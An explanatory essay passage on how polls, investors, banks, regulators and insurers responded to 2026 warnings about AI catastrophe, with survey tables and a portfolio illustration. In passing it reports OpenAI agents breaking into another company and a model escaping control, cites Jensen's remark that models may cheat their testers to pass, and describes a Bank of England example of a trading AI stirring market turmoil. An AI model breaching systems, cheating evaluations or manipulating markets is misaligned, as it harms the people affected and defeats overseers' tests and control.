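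Quinnipiac University found no rise in the share of adults who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. It was 55% in a March poll of 1,397 adults and 53% in late September, after two weeks of warnings. This does not prove that the warnings failed, because a person could reasonably become more frightened of extinction without expecting AI to make their daily life worse. But it suggests that the public did not turn against AI in general that month.

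YouGov's question is the better test because it is about the end of the human race. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among American liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In the week of the warnings, YouGov also reported growing worry in Britain in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, though that title refers to AI's impact in general.

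The 19-point rise among liberals is larger than almost any effect in the experiments on messages. But it built up over three years, and other figures suggest that most of it came before Coxon resigned. Pew Research Center has asked every year since 2021 whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI's growing use in daily life, and it reports the answers in *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026).

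| Year | All adults more concerned than excited | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

The national figure jumped after ChatGPT appeared and has barely moved since, but Democrats have overtaken Republicans in concern. Among liberal Democrats, concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in June 2026, about the same increase as YouGov found among liberals. Pew asked about general concern over AI and YouGov about extinction, so the similarity could be partly a coincidence. Still, Pew finished its survey three months before the September warnings, which is a reason to doubt that they caused the whole rise in liberals' fear of extinction.

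### Why the parties changed places

Liberals and Democrats have become more worried about AI. The share of Democrats who expect it to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the share of Republicans stayed at about 70%. Common Dreams describes an Associated Press poll in which about two thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment in September 2026, up from about half in 2025. Fox News found in December 2025 that the share of liberals who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen by 13 points in two years.

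This pattern suggests that most of the newly worried were not persuaded by arguments about misaligned goals, since someone persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares would have no special reason to worry more about water supplies. A more likely explanation is that many liberals came to dislike the AI industry as a whole and now give the more pessimistic answer to any question about it. Trump's support for the industry probably contributed, since voters often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they already like or dislike. The same process could have reassured conservatives. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it does not easily explain why the Republican decline began in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

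The gap between the parties also depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 17% of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while 26% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters saw a significant risk. A few days later, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said that the risks of AI were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A firm belief in doom therefore seems to be a minority view that has little to do with party, whereas some people who agree with general statements about AI's risks seem to be expressing a political attitude. Campaigners who want support from both parties have reason to worry about the partisan gap on general questions, because laws on an issue associated with one party are harder to pass when the other holds power.

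By the autumn, Americans had not fully divided along party lines over AI. In an Associated Press-NORC poll published on 8 October, few thought either party had an advantage in handling it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 67% in the same poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But his overall approval was 38% in early exit polls in November, so much of that disapproval may have been about Trump rather than AI.

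### Distrust of the companies

Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans did not trust the leaders of AI companies at all, 29% did not trust them much, and only 3% trusted them a lot. Trust was already low in December 2025. In a Tavern Research poll of 2,257 likely voters that month, 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety", according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). Demand Progress, which commissioned that poll, campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, but Quinnipiac also found low trust.

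People can distrust AI executives and still share the fear that some of them express. A listener who thinks Amodei is dishonest may dismiss his warning as marketing, or may conclude that the danger is worse because a dishonest man runs an AI company. The polls can't separate these reactions, because none included questions about whose warning people had heard or whether they believed it.

Distrust also helps explain why more people fear human misuse than autonomous AI. People who think a powerful few will use the technology badly can fear it without a theory of machine goals. Yet distrust did not always lead people to want someone else in charge. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, they split between the technology industry itself (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). By September 2026, most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials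 to play a major part in setting safety standards, but they did not have to choose between regulators on that question.

### Why nobody can isolate the warnings

Even a large jump in concern between August and late September would have had several possible causes. In the same few weeks, people heard Hubinger's estimate, learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and heard a senator propose a ban and the president reject it. All this happened during an election campaign in which candidates were arguing about data centres. Each of these events made the others more newsworthy. Coxon's post might have attracted little attention in a quieter year, and the hacking might have remained a story for specialists if nobody had resigned.

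The Engagious dial tests from July and August give some reason to think the hacking shifted opinion, since participants responded better to the story of the escaped OpenAI model than to executives' warnings. But they were responding to a script, and the tests took place before Coxon resigned.

Most Canadians, Britons and Germans also saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. They were not about to vote in the American midterm elections, so fear can reach that level without an American campaign. But they had read about the same hacking and warnings, so comparing countries does not separate the effects of the two. The poll also does not show whether opinion in those countries changed, because Politico had no earlier results for the question there.

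Pollsters who were already running a survey on 8 September could make a better comparison, between people who answered just before the resignation and those who answered just after it. Pollsters could also return to a well-chosen sample with identical questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) provides a good starting point, since Annenberg asked about 1,300 Americans the same core questions about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Those two waves show how much opinion drifts when nothing dramatic happens, and a third would show whether September was different. Any change in the third wave would still reflect the combined effect of everything that had happened since the second.

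### From October to December

General concern about AI persisted after news coverage shifted to other subjects. In the Associated Press-NORC poll published in October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About three quarters of Democrats thought it was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. About 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half considered competing with China that important, though it was the main reason Trump had given for not slowing down.

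CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most voters in November's exit polls expected AI to do more harm than good. Quinnipiac's polls in March and September had similar results.

A Russian poll from the same month suggests that people outside the West worry too. Russian Field surveyed 1,800 adults online from 3 to 6 November and asked whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026), 18% called them definitely justified and 41% more justified than not, while 31% thought them exaggerated. The newspaper says that more than 60% found them justified, although its figures add up to 59%. The share who found the fears justified rose with age, from 49% of people under 30 to 68% of those over 60. In the American poll from October, by contrast, people under 30 were more concerned than people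 over 60.

None of these autumn polls repeated the questions about human survival that Politico and Quinnipiac had asked in September. Concern about AI stayed high for at least two months, but it had already been high for years. Nobody has shown whether fear of extinction in particular lasted or faded the way experimental effects often do.

### Importance, votes and behaviour

A month after the warnings, AI was still a middling election issue. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published on 8 October, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote. The economy ranked first of 16 issues, at 84%, and AI ranked eleventh, just behind gun policy and just ahead of the size of the federal government. AI ranked ninth among supporters of Democratic candidates (54%) and twelfth among supporters of Republican candidates (34%).

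The difference between this 44% and Jain's 6% from June doesn't show a sevenfold rise in salience, because the two polls asked different questions. Jain's voters could name only two issues, so choosing AI meant leaving out something like food prices or health care, whereas Pew's respondents could call all 16 issues very important. The Pew result is still respectable for a subject that hardly featured in earlier elections, and it put AI slightly ahead of environment and climate policy (41%), which campaigners have worked on for decades. But people who called AI very important may have been thinking of jobs, electricity bills or a building site near their home rather than catastrophe.

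Voters could act on their views through ballot measures on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that companies need to train and run AI systems. They approved limits in 40 of 41 measures, including a ban on building data centres in Ohio and a 180-day halt in Maine, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). One of the 41 was a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage, so the count slightly overstates the number of data centre measures. In the CBS exit polls, more than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote, and large majorities opposed having one in their community.

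Most of the opposition to data centres was about local harms rather than the risk of extinction. Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo had asked 1,000 Americans in August to explain their views in their own words. Some 28% mentioned the environment, 15% mentioned quality-of-life problems such as noise, and 10% mentioned the cost of water and electricity. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. Opposition was already strong before September, with 65% opposing data centres in their communities. The researchers also found that opponents were more likely to support Democrats, even after allowing for party, ideology and background. Data centres may have won votes for Democrats, or people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have adopted the party's view.

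The result may still affect the risk of catastrophe. A ban on new data centres limits the computing power available for training, whatever people's reasons for voting for it. If enough places passed one, it could slow AI development more than a petition signed by people who sincerely fear extinction. It could also just move construction to another state or country, with no gain in safety.

Everyday behaviour changed much less than votes. SmarterArticles imagines a person who reads Hubinger's estimate, mentions it to whoever is in the room and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email. Survey results are consistent with this scene. In the October 2025 survey in which 53% thought AI would probably destroy humanity, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. By December 2025, Fox News found that 48% of voters used AI at least monthly, up six points from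 June, while worry about AI was growing.

Some sceptics conclude that people do not mean what they tell pollsters about AI risk. Continued chatbot use is poor evidence for that, because a person who stopped would bear all the inconvenience without measurably reducing the risk. People who worry about climate change still drive to work for the same reason. The low priority people give AI is better evidence, since naming it as a top issue involves no inconvenience, and hardly any believers did so in June.

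Another possibility is that people believe in the danger but see nothing they could do about it. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots come back to kill people, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know."

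## What investors, banks and financial regulators say and do

People in finance can respond to a danger in ways that most voters cannot. They can sell shares, buy insurance, charge more for a loan or, if they are regulators, tell a bank to prepare. Few are known to have done any of these things out of concern that AI might kill people on a vast scale. Their inaction is weak evidence that they have examined and rejected the catastrophe argument, because a fund manager who accepted all of it might still have little reason to change a portfolio. Investors' statements are often better evidence of their beliefs on this subject than their investments are.

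### A vote at a private conference

In spring 2025, Paul Tudor Jones, who made his name by profiting from the 1987 stock market crash, described a private technology conference he had attended. It had 35 to 40 participants, including one developer from each of the four largest AI companies, according to AdvisorAnalyst's *Paul Tudor Jones on AI Risk, Market Bubbles*, an account of a podcast he later recorded. Participants moved to one side of the room if they agreed that there is a 10% chance that AI will kill half of humanity in the next 20 years, and to the other side if they disagreed.

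Jones said on CNBC on 6 May 2025 that the "vast majority" disagreed, according to the transcript in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Paul Tudor Jones To CNBC*. All four developers agreed, and Jones sided with them.

A 10% chance of four billion deaths is equivalent to 400 million deaths on average. Each person would have a 5% chance of dying this way within 20 years, or about a quarter of one per cent a year, which is roughly a 40-year-old American's current annual risk of death from all other causes. Four billion deaths would not be extinction, and under Bostrom's definition the threat would not be an existential risk if the survivors rebuilt. In the same interview, Jones also cited Elon Musk's 20% chance that AI annihilates humanity, which is twice as likely as the first scenario and would kill twice as many people.

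The vote shows little about how worried the other participants were. Someone who put the chance at 3% had to vote the same way as someone who put it at zero, although 3% is far too high to ignore by Price's "big bang, low bar" standard. A show of hands on 1%, 3% and 10% would have been more informative.

Jones told CNBC that he was not a tech expert. He was moved because the people building the technology were calling it dangerous and nobody was acting on it. He believed them, but Axios' *Paul Tudor Jones issues warnings about AI, tariffs* noted that he was vague about their reasoning, beyond mentioning "biohacking" and "weapons".

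Their agreement is some evidence, since they gave it in private and against the majority. But people who build language models have no special knowledge of how epidemics spread or how governments respond to them. Axios also included a reply from biosecurity experts, who think AI could help detect a new outbreak while it is still small. Early detection might reduce deaths, though that depends on the defenders' tools working as well as the attackers'.

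On the podcast, in April 2026, Jones recalled another answer that had disturbed him. When someone pressed the developers on how the safety problem would be solved, most said they expected people to act once an accident had killed 50 or 100 million. Jones's version of the argument about ruin was that people have always innovated by building something, breaking it and improving it, which works only if they can survive the breakage. He added that Congress took just 18 months after the first atomic bombs to create the Atomic Energy Commission.

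Jones's peers may have moved towards his view since. In May 2026, the Swedish report *Miljardärens hårda dom*, published by Dagens PS, quoted his estimate that about 80% of participants at a recent AI conference supported some form of regulation, up from about 20% a year earlier. The estimate is one man's account of a small and unusual gathering. Participants could also want regulation because of fake videos, which Jones was discussing at the time, without expecting AI to kill anyone.

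### An essay that leaves extinction to the end

Jones talked about mass death on television in May 2025. By 11 June he was telling Bloomberg TV that job losses would widen the divide between rich and poor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Paul Tudor Jones Fears AI Job Losses Will Worsen Social Division* (2025). Two weeks later he published a TIME essay that put jobs first and extinction last.

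Jones (2025), in *I've Spent My Life Measuring Risk*, opened by reporting that unemployment among recent college graduates stood at 5.8%, which he said was above the national rate for the first time in 45 years of records. He then quoted Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. If that happened, Jones wrote, the cost of supporting the unemployed could bankrupt states and cities, and a heavily indebted federal government could not rescue them. Bond prices would collapse, causing share prices to fall too. Readers in finance can follow this argument without knowing how AI works.

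He drew a comparison with past crises, blaming the crash of 1987, the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and the financial crisis of 2008 on people who "sold optionality on something they did not fully understand". An option is a right to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. The seller collects a fee immediately and may owe far more later. Before 2008, for example, the insurer AIG earned steady fees by promising to cover losses on mortgage securities, and it needed a government rescue when the losses came.

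Jones was attacking a bill in Congress that would have stopped American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. In his terms, the country would be selling an option, gaining somewhat faster growth now but giving up its right to respond if the technology turned out to be dangerous. This is the essay's best argument because it doesn't depend on any probability of extinction. Even someone who thinks the risk is tiny can see that promising not to react for ten years is a poor deal when the technology changes every few months.

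The comparison is weaker as evidence about catastrophe. All three crashes were recoverable, and in 1998 and 2008 banks or governments were still able to organise a rescue. The fall in technology shares in 2000 is also an exception to the rule. Jones described it on the podcast as "different" from 1987 and 1998, and it is the crash that most resembles what might happen if the AI investment boom ends badly.

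The essay turns to extinction about two thirds of the way through. Jones called it the most dangerous aspect and said that, sadly, he had left it for last. On the podcast, he told investors to write like newspaper journalists and put the most important thing first. He may have left extinction for last because the job figures were new and the bill was before Congress. A year later, Engagious recommended that campaigners use much the same order as the essay, with jobs at the start and the threat to humanity near the end.

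He also told TIME's readers that four leading developers had agreed with the proposition about half of humanity, but left out that most of the room had disagreed. The omission made the essay more alarming and less accurate.

Most of what he asked for would do little to prevent mass death. He wanted Congress to drop the ban on state laws, require watermarks on AI-made content, punish AI fraud and set up a commission on sharing the gains from higher productivity. Only his call for talks with China on shared safety protocols was aimed directly at preventing a catastrophe. He thought China accounted for just 5% of the danger that someone would use AI in a way that imperils humanity, and terrorists and others for 95%. He reasoned that no leader strong enough to run a country wants to be remembered for ending the human race. That reasoning applies to deliberate attacks, but a government can also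 cause a disaster by accident.

On 1 July 2025, six days after the essay appeared, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban. Many state officials had also opposed the ban, so it is unclear how much Jones contributed to its removal.

### Fearing AI and buying the shares

Dagens PS also reported that Jones was still investing in AI companies. It is mostly unfair to accuse him of not meaning his warnings on that basis, though critics of catastrophe arguments often treat such investments as proof of insincerity.

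A 10% risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.5% a year, or 0.13% in any three months. Jones is a trader, and his positions may last for weeks or months. AdvisorAnalyst describes him as looking for cheap assets that few people own and that some event is about to push up in price. Over a period that short, a 0.13% chance of disaster hardly matters compared with ordinary market movements.

Selling would not make anyone safer either. When Jones buys shares on the stock exchange, his money goes to the previous owner, not to the company. If he sold them, somebody else would own them and the research would continue. A widespread refusal to hold AI shares would lower their price and make it harder for companies to raise money, but one fund can't cause that. An investor who buys new shares directly from an AI company, however, does help pay for its computers.

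His purchases are therefore weak evidence about his beliefs, and they do not make the warning more credible. A pessimist and a sceptic could hold the same shares for the same three months. A sacrifice, such as giving up profitable investments in new AI companies or spending heavily on safety research, would be stronger evidence.

Paul Tudor Jones told CNBC in 2025 that markets were "irrelevant" to AI risk because the threat was existential. A year later he called AI the most underpriced risk of all, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Paul Tudor Jones on Why AI Is the Most Underpriced Risk*. The two statements are consistent only if they refer to different dangers. Markets can underprice mass unemployment or a crash in technology shares, since people will still be around to settle their trades, but it is hard to say what the right price for extinction would be.

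### Bridgewater's two messages

Greg Jensen is one of three chief investment officers at Bridgewater, among the world's largest hedge funds, and he invested early in both OpenAI and Anthropic. On 11 September 2026, in the week that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made news, Jensen said that AI could wipe out humanity. He reasoned that if people can create something smarter than themselves that pursues its own goals, "the rest follows logically" (McIntyre, 2026, *Chief Of World's Largest Hedge Fund Says AI Could Kill People*).

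The end of humanity doesn't quite follow from a clever machine with goals. Most of Carlsmith's premises cover the steps in between, including whether engineers can give the machine acceptable goals and whether people would correct early failures. But Jensen, unlike Jones, had understood the argument itself and could say which premise he thought the argument depended on most.

Jensen also had evidence from his own job running Bridgewater's AI laboratory. According to 东方财富网's *桥水基金高管：或许要“闹出人命后”人类才会出手遏制AI* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, AI had almost caught up in two and a half years with the system Bridgewater spent decades building from human judgement. He expected it to beat all of the firm's human investors combined within a few more years. Few outsiders can compare AI with skilled professionals so directly. The comparison is good evidence of how fast AI is improving, but it doesn't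 show whether anyone can control it.

On control, he pointed to the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. He said that models may cheat their testers because they want to pass, and imagined one becoming so frustrated that it decided to kill the testers instead. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe does not depend on AI feeling frustration.

Jensen compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic spread across the world, and said that, judging by history, nobody will act until AI starts killing people. Jones's developers had expected the same. Jensen favoured slowing the industry down, holding developers responsible for crimes their AI programs commit, and taxing machine labour as governments tax wages. 东方财富网 reports that in the same week Jones compared the coming of AI to waiting for a category 6 hurricane, one above the top of the official scale.

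In a July note to Bridgewater's clients, however, Jensen and his two fellow chief investment officers had treated regulation mainly as a threat to investment. They wrote that it has a crucial role in preventing harm, as CNA's *Government engagement with AI creates more uncertainty for investors, Bridgewater CIOs warn* reported, but warned that government involvement could slow progress, reduce the return on the vast sums companies are spending on AI, or make that return harder to predict.

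Wanting a rule is consistent with warning clients that it will cost them money. The two messages show how warnings of AI catastrophe can affect a portfolio even if no one managing it believes them. Once enough voters fear AI, politicians may restrict it and AI shares may fall, so even investors who think the fear is absurd need to know how many people share it.

Ray Dalio, who founded Bridgewater, worries instead about wealth and inequality. Pringle (2026), in *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*, reports that he expects AI to bring a huge rise in productivity and also a bubble with "devastating effects on many people". The headline presents this as agreeing with the doomers, but the financial press often uses "doomer" just to mean someone who expects share prices to fall.

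### What the analysts worry about

Jones and Jensen are unusual. In the week of the Anthropic warnings, Axios asked several company analysts whether an AI apocalypse concerned them, for its article *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. Naveen Sarma of S&P said, "No," and told Axios that whether a company might end civilisation did not come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh, head of technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said the focus was on how much revenue the companies could earn, given how fast they had grown.

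The warnings might even help AI companies, because if AI is dangerous enough to threaten everyone, businesses and governments will have to buy it to defend themselves, when before they could choose not to. Anthropic was expecting to sell shares to the public for the first time, and Singh thought a company wants this kind of attention while it is presenting itself to investors.

The argument makes sense for cyberattacks, since a bank that fears hackers who use AI may well pay for AI to look for security flaws in its software. It makes little sense for an AI system that escapes human control, because buying more AI could add to the danger.

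Not everyone Axios spoke to expected the talk to be good for business. The investor Paul Kedrosky said that investors were "all over the map" and that some feared it would backfire, because the White House might respond by taking a stake in the company and reducing existing shareholders' share. Bridgewater's note raised a similar political worry.

Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, found it "telling" that Anthropic's founder had put a number on the danger. As an investor, though, he was far more worried about operational and security failures. His example was the faulty software update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, and CrowdStrike's shares lost about a third of their value within weeks. Analysts can analyze an event like that because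 it has a date, a cause and a cost, and the next one will probably hurt some companies more than others.

Four people are too few to represent Wall Street, and Axios asked them about investments, not their private fears. Malek might worry about extinction and still give the same answer. But their replies agree on the main point, and they describe what employers pay analysts for.

### A loss after which nobody gets paid

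Axios noted that existential risk is hard to hedge. Hedging means buying something that gains value when the rest of a portfolio loses it. No such purchase works against extinction, because no one would be alive to pay out or collect.

Traders have long joked about betting on the end of the world. Art Cashin, who spent decades on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, used to say that as a young man during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, he tried to sell when he heard a rumour that missiles were flying. An older trader told him to buy instead, because prices would recover if the rumour was false and the trade would never settle if it was true.

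The same logic applies to a whole portfolio. Suppose an investor is choosing between AI shares and other shares for the next ten years and expects one of three outcomes. The figures are invented.

| Outcome | Chance | $100 in AI shares becomes | $100 in other shares becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds and people stay in control | 60% | $300 | $150 |
| AI disappoints | 30% | $50 | $130 |
| Extinction | 10% | $0 | $0 |

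The bottom row is the same for both choices, so it can't affect which is better. If the investor survives, AI shares will be worth $217 on average and other shares $143. If the chance of extinction rises from 10% to 50% and success stays twice as likely as disappointment, these averages don't change, so the investor buys the same shares.

The result changes if a higher chance of extinction lowers the chance of success but not the chance of disappointment. That may be the more realistic assumption, since an AI that disappoints everyone is unlikely to take over the world. With the chance of disappointment fixed at 30%, AI shares remain the better choice until the chance of extinction passes 54%. Above that, anyone still alive after ten years is probably living in a world where AI disappointed, and would have earned more from other investments. A person as pessimistic as Yudkowsky might therefore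 avoid AI shares for purely financial reasons. At the 20% chance of annihilation that Jones quoted from Musk, the danger is hardly a financial reason to avoid them.

A disaster with survivors, such as the one in Jones's proposition about half of humanity, would leave somebody to collect on a hedge when share prices fell. In early 2020 the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by 34% in about five weeks, and investors who owned put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price, made large profits. But a put option pays only if the bank or clearing house behind it can still pay, which would be doubtful after four billion deaths. Such options also expire, usually within a year or two, so an investor would have to keep buying new ones for as long as the danger lasted.

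Fund managers' career incentives also discourage them from acting on extinction warnings. Clients compare them with other managers or with the market as a whole, so a manager who sold every AI share in 2023 and was wrong about the timing would have lost clients within a couple of years. Keeping the shares and being wrong about extinction carries no such risk, because no clients would be left. Even a manager who personally thinks the risk is 10% therefore has a strong professional incentive to invest as if it were zero.

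People who expect doom can save less or borrow more, as well as change which shares they hold, and a large enough shift in saving or borrowing might show up in bond yields. But holding AI shares, or leaving extinction out of a report, is very weak evidence that a fund manager or analyst thinks the warnings are wrong.

### What surveys of business leaders can add

No published survey has measured what a representative sample of people in finance believe about human extinction, so their opinion as a group is unknown.

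The figure that journalists quoted most often is now dated, and it came from business leaders in general. At a Yale University summit for chief executives in June 2023, 119 of them answered questions about AI, CNN reported. 34% said AI could destroy humanity within ten years, and 8% said within five. The other 58% said this could never happen and they were not worried.

News reports added the first two figures and said that 42% of chief executives thought AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years. That was about 50 of the 119 respondents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nine points, and this one was not random, because the respondents were all attending a particular event. They ran retailers, drinks companies, drug makers and media groups, among others, so most had no special knowledge of AI or finance. They answered within weeks of the one-sentence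 statement on extinction. The word "could" also sets a low standard, as the much larger polls of September 2026 showed again.

The result does count against the idea that business leaders dismissed the warnings. In a separate question, 58% said that concern about an AI catastrophe was not overstated. Many of them must have then approved spending on AI, as one would expect from the reasoning about portfolios.

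Bank of America's monthly survey asks fund managers to name the biggest tail risk. In November 2025, 45% chose an AI bubble, meaning that AI shares might crash because the technology earns too little. That is nearly the opposite of the fear that AI will become too powerful, and a fund manager who calls AI the greatest danger could mean either.

The broader argument does appear in the business pages. In *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (The Irish Times, June 2026), a columnist who admitted to not being an expert concluded that AI is definitely dangerous and that governments should try to regulate it but will probably fail. The columnist defended the comparison with nuclear weapons and called the possibility of AI-designed pathogens "terrifying". The columnist answered the charge of ignorance by saying that citizens of a democracy have a right to help decide how to manage dangerous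 technologies, as they did with the atomic bomb. That is a good reason to let non-experts take part, but it doesn't help them judge how large the risk is.

### Banks and the Mythos model

The Irish Times column gave one example of the danger, Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic withheld the model from general release in April 2026 because it was so good at finding security flaws in software, including some that human experts had missed for years. Criminals with such a tool might break into almost any computer system, and banks are an obvious target.

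Regulators reacted to this far faster than to any open letter. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large American banks to a meeting about Mythos. According to press reports, they wanted the banks to understand what such models could do and to protect their systems against cyberattacks. The reports do not mention extinction.

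The banks' chief executives could act on this warning, which helps explain why it got a meeting. Each bank already had a head of security, a budget and a list of systems to repair. The loss would also fall on the bank itself, perhaps within months. None of that applies to the claim that AI might take control from humanity at some unknown date.

By July, CNA reported, the US government had stepped up its oversight of new models and was setting up a group to share information about security holes that advanced AI had found. People who fear a catastrophe have some reason to welcome this, because an AI system trying to escape human control would probably have to break into other computers, as OpenAI's agents did, and every hole a bank closes makes that a little harder. But even perfect security at a bank would not change the next model's goals or keep others from misusing it.

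### How regulators shrink the problem

The Financial Stability Board brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the world's largest economies. It took up AI in a long report in November 2024 and wrote about the subject again in a letter of 28 August 2026. The 2024 report concentrated on four weaknesses:

- Many banks rely on the same few suppliers of computing and AI models, so one failure could affect them all.
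- Firms that use similar models may buy and sell the same things at the same moment.
- AI helps criminals to attack banks and deceive their customers.
- Banks may not understand how their models work or what data went into them.

The report, written mainly for governments and supervisors, recommended that they collect better information, check whether existing rules were adequate and improve their own skills. The board can't give orders to a bank, and its advice takes effect only when national authorities adopt it.

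The report did borrow one idea from the literature on catastrophe, warning that "misaligned" AI systems might act outside legal and ethical limits and damage financial stability. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee gave a clearer example in April 2025. A trading system designed to make a profit might learn that it makes more money when markets are in turmoil, and then act to make turmoil more likely, without anyone having told it to.

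This is a smaller version of Carlsmith's argument, applied to trading. A supervisor can address this version by requiring tests, limiting what the system may trade and insisting that a person can shut it down. Some of these practices could also be useful with more dangerous systems. But a central bank's duties stop at the financial system, so although it will notice a model that manipulates bond prices, it has no authority over a laboratory that trains a model to do biology.

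Financial advisers also narrow the problem. Jones had said on the podcast that an AI accident could kill hundreds of millions of people, if not billions. In its lessons for advisers, AdvisorAnalyst turned this into a "systemic risk category", meaning that unclear regulation and mass job losses could hurt portfolios in ways that markets had not yet priced. The change is not dishonest, because advisers can discuss those risks with clients, but it leaves out the deaths Jones warned about.

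### Why insurers are stepping back

If a danger is insurable, people can judge roughly how large it is from the price of insurance, and insurers have a reason to insist on precautions. Fire insurers helped spread sprinklers and building codes this way. Some people hope insurance could do the same for AI, but several insurers have been trying to avoid covering AI risks.

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A business whose policy contains one must pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself, buy separate cover or use AI more cautiously. Other firms have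 begun to insure AI risks, and at Lloyd's of London a business can buy cover against losses from an AI tool that performs badly.

These policies deal with problems such as false statements, bad advice and broken software. Insurers worry that many customers could claim at once. They are not trying to avoid claims for human extinction, because there would be no one to pay.

An insurer that sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year, expects to pay about $100 million. If the claims are unrelated, like house fires in different cities, the total will rarely be far from that, and a reserve of $130 million is almost certainly enough. But if all 10,000 customers use the same AI model, and the only danger is a 1% chance each year that the model fails for everyone, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is still $100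 million a year. An executive at the insurance broker Aon made the same point about AI agents, saying that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not one mishap that causes 10,000 losses at the same time.

The CrowdStrike failure was a mild preview. Parametrix, which specialises in insurance against computer outages, estimated that the failure cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion and that insurance covered only 10% to 20% of the loss.

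Governments have sometimes intervened when a possible loss was too large for insurers. Congress limited the liability of nuclear power companies in 1957, partly because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Insurers withdrew terrorism coverage after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the cost of future attacks. Both arrangements assume that the government will still exist and be able to pay.

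This also limits what Jensen's proposal could achieve. Making developers liable for harm their systems cause would make them more careful about harms they could afford to pay for. But if an AI-designed virus killed four billion people, damages at the $10 million per life that American agencies use would come to $40,000 trillion, or about 350 years of the world's economic output. Ten million dollars per life is too high for most countries, but a hundredth of that would still bankrupt any company. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the developer, a larger one costs it nothing extra, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no additional reason to prevent the larger one.

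## What bond prices reveal about investors' beliefs

Fear of extinction may not change which shares people hold, but it should make them save less. Money put aside for 2056 is wasted if nobody is alive to spend it, while people can enjoy a holiday this year whether or not humanity survives. If enough people expected extinction and saved less, governments and companies would have to offer higher interest rates to borrow.

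Interest rates on government bonds might show what investors believe, including those who would never discuss the end of the world in an interview. Investors hold trillions of dollars of US government bonds, so a mistaken belief could cost them a great deal. But many other things move interest rates, and hopes for AI should move them in the same direction as fears.

### Why fear should raise interest rates

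A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else. Its yield is the return a new buyer earns by holding it until repayment. When many owners want to sell, the price falls and the yield rises. Inflation reduces what savers' money will buy, so they care about the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. The US Treasury sells some bonds whose repayments rise with consumer prices, and their yield measures the real rate fairly directly.

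Economists often start from a simple approximation:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly probability of extinction + risk aversion × growth rate

Impatience is how much people prefer having something now to having it in a year, even if they are sure to get it. Risk aversion is the number in Charles Jones's models for how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If risk aversion is 2 and people expect to be 2% richer next year, an extra dollar next year is worth about 4% less to them than an extra dollar today.

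With impatience of 1%, no risk of extinction, risk aversion of 2 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 1% + 0% + 2 × 2% = 5%. If everyone comes to believe that humanity has a 1% chance of dying out each year, the rate rises to 6%. But it also rises to 6% if nobody fears extinction and everyone expects growth of 2.5% instead of 2%, so the yield alone isn't enough to tell which belief changed.

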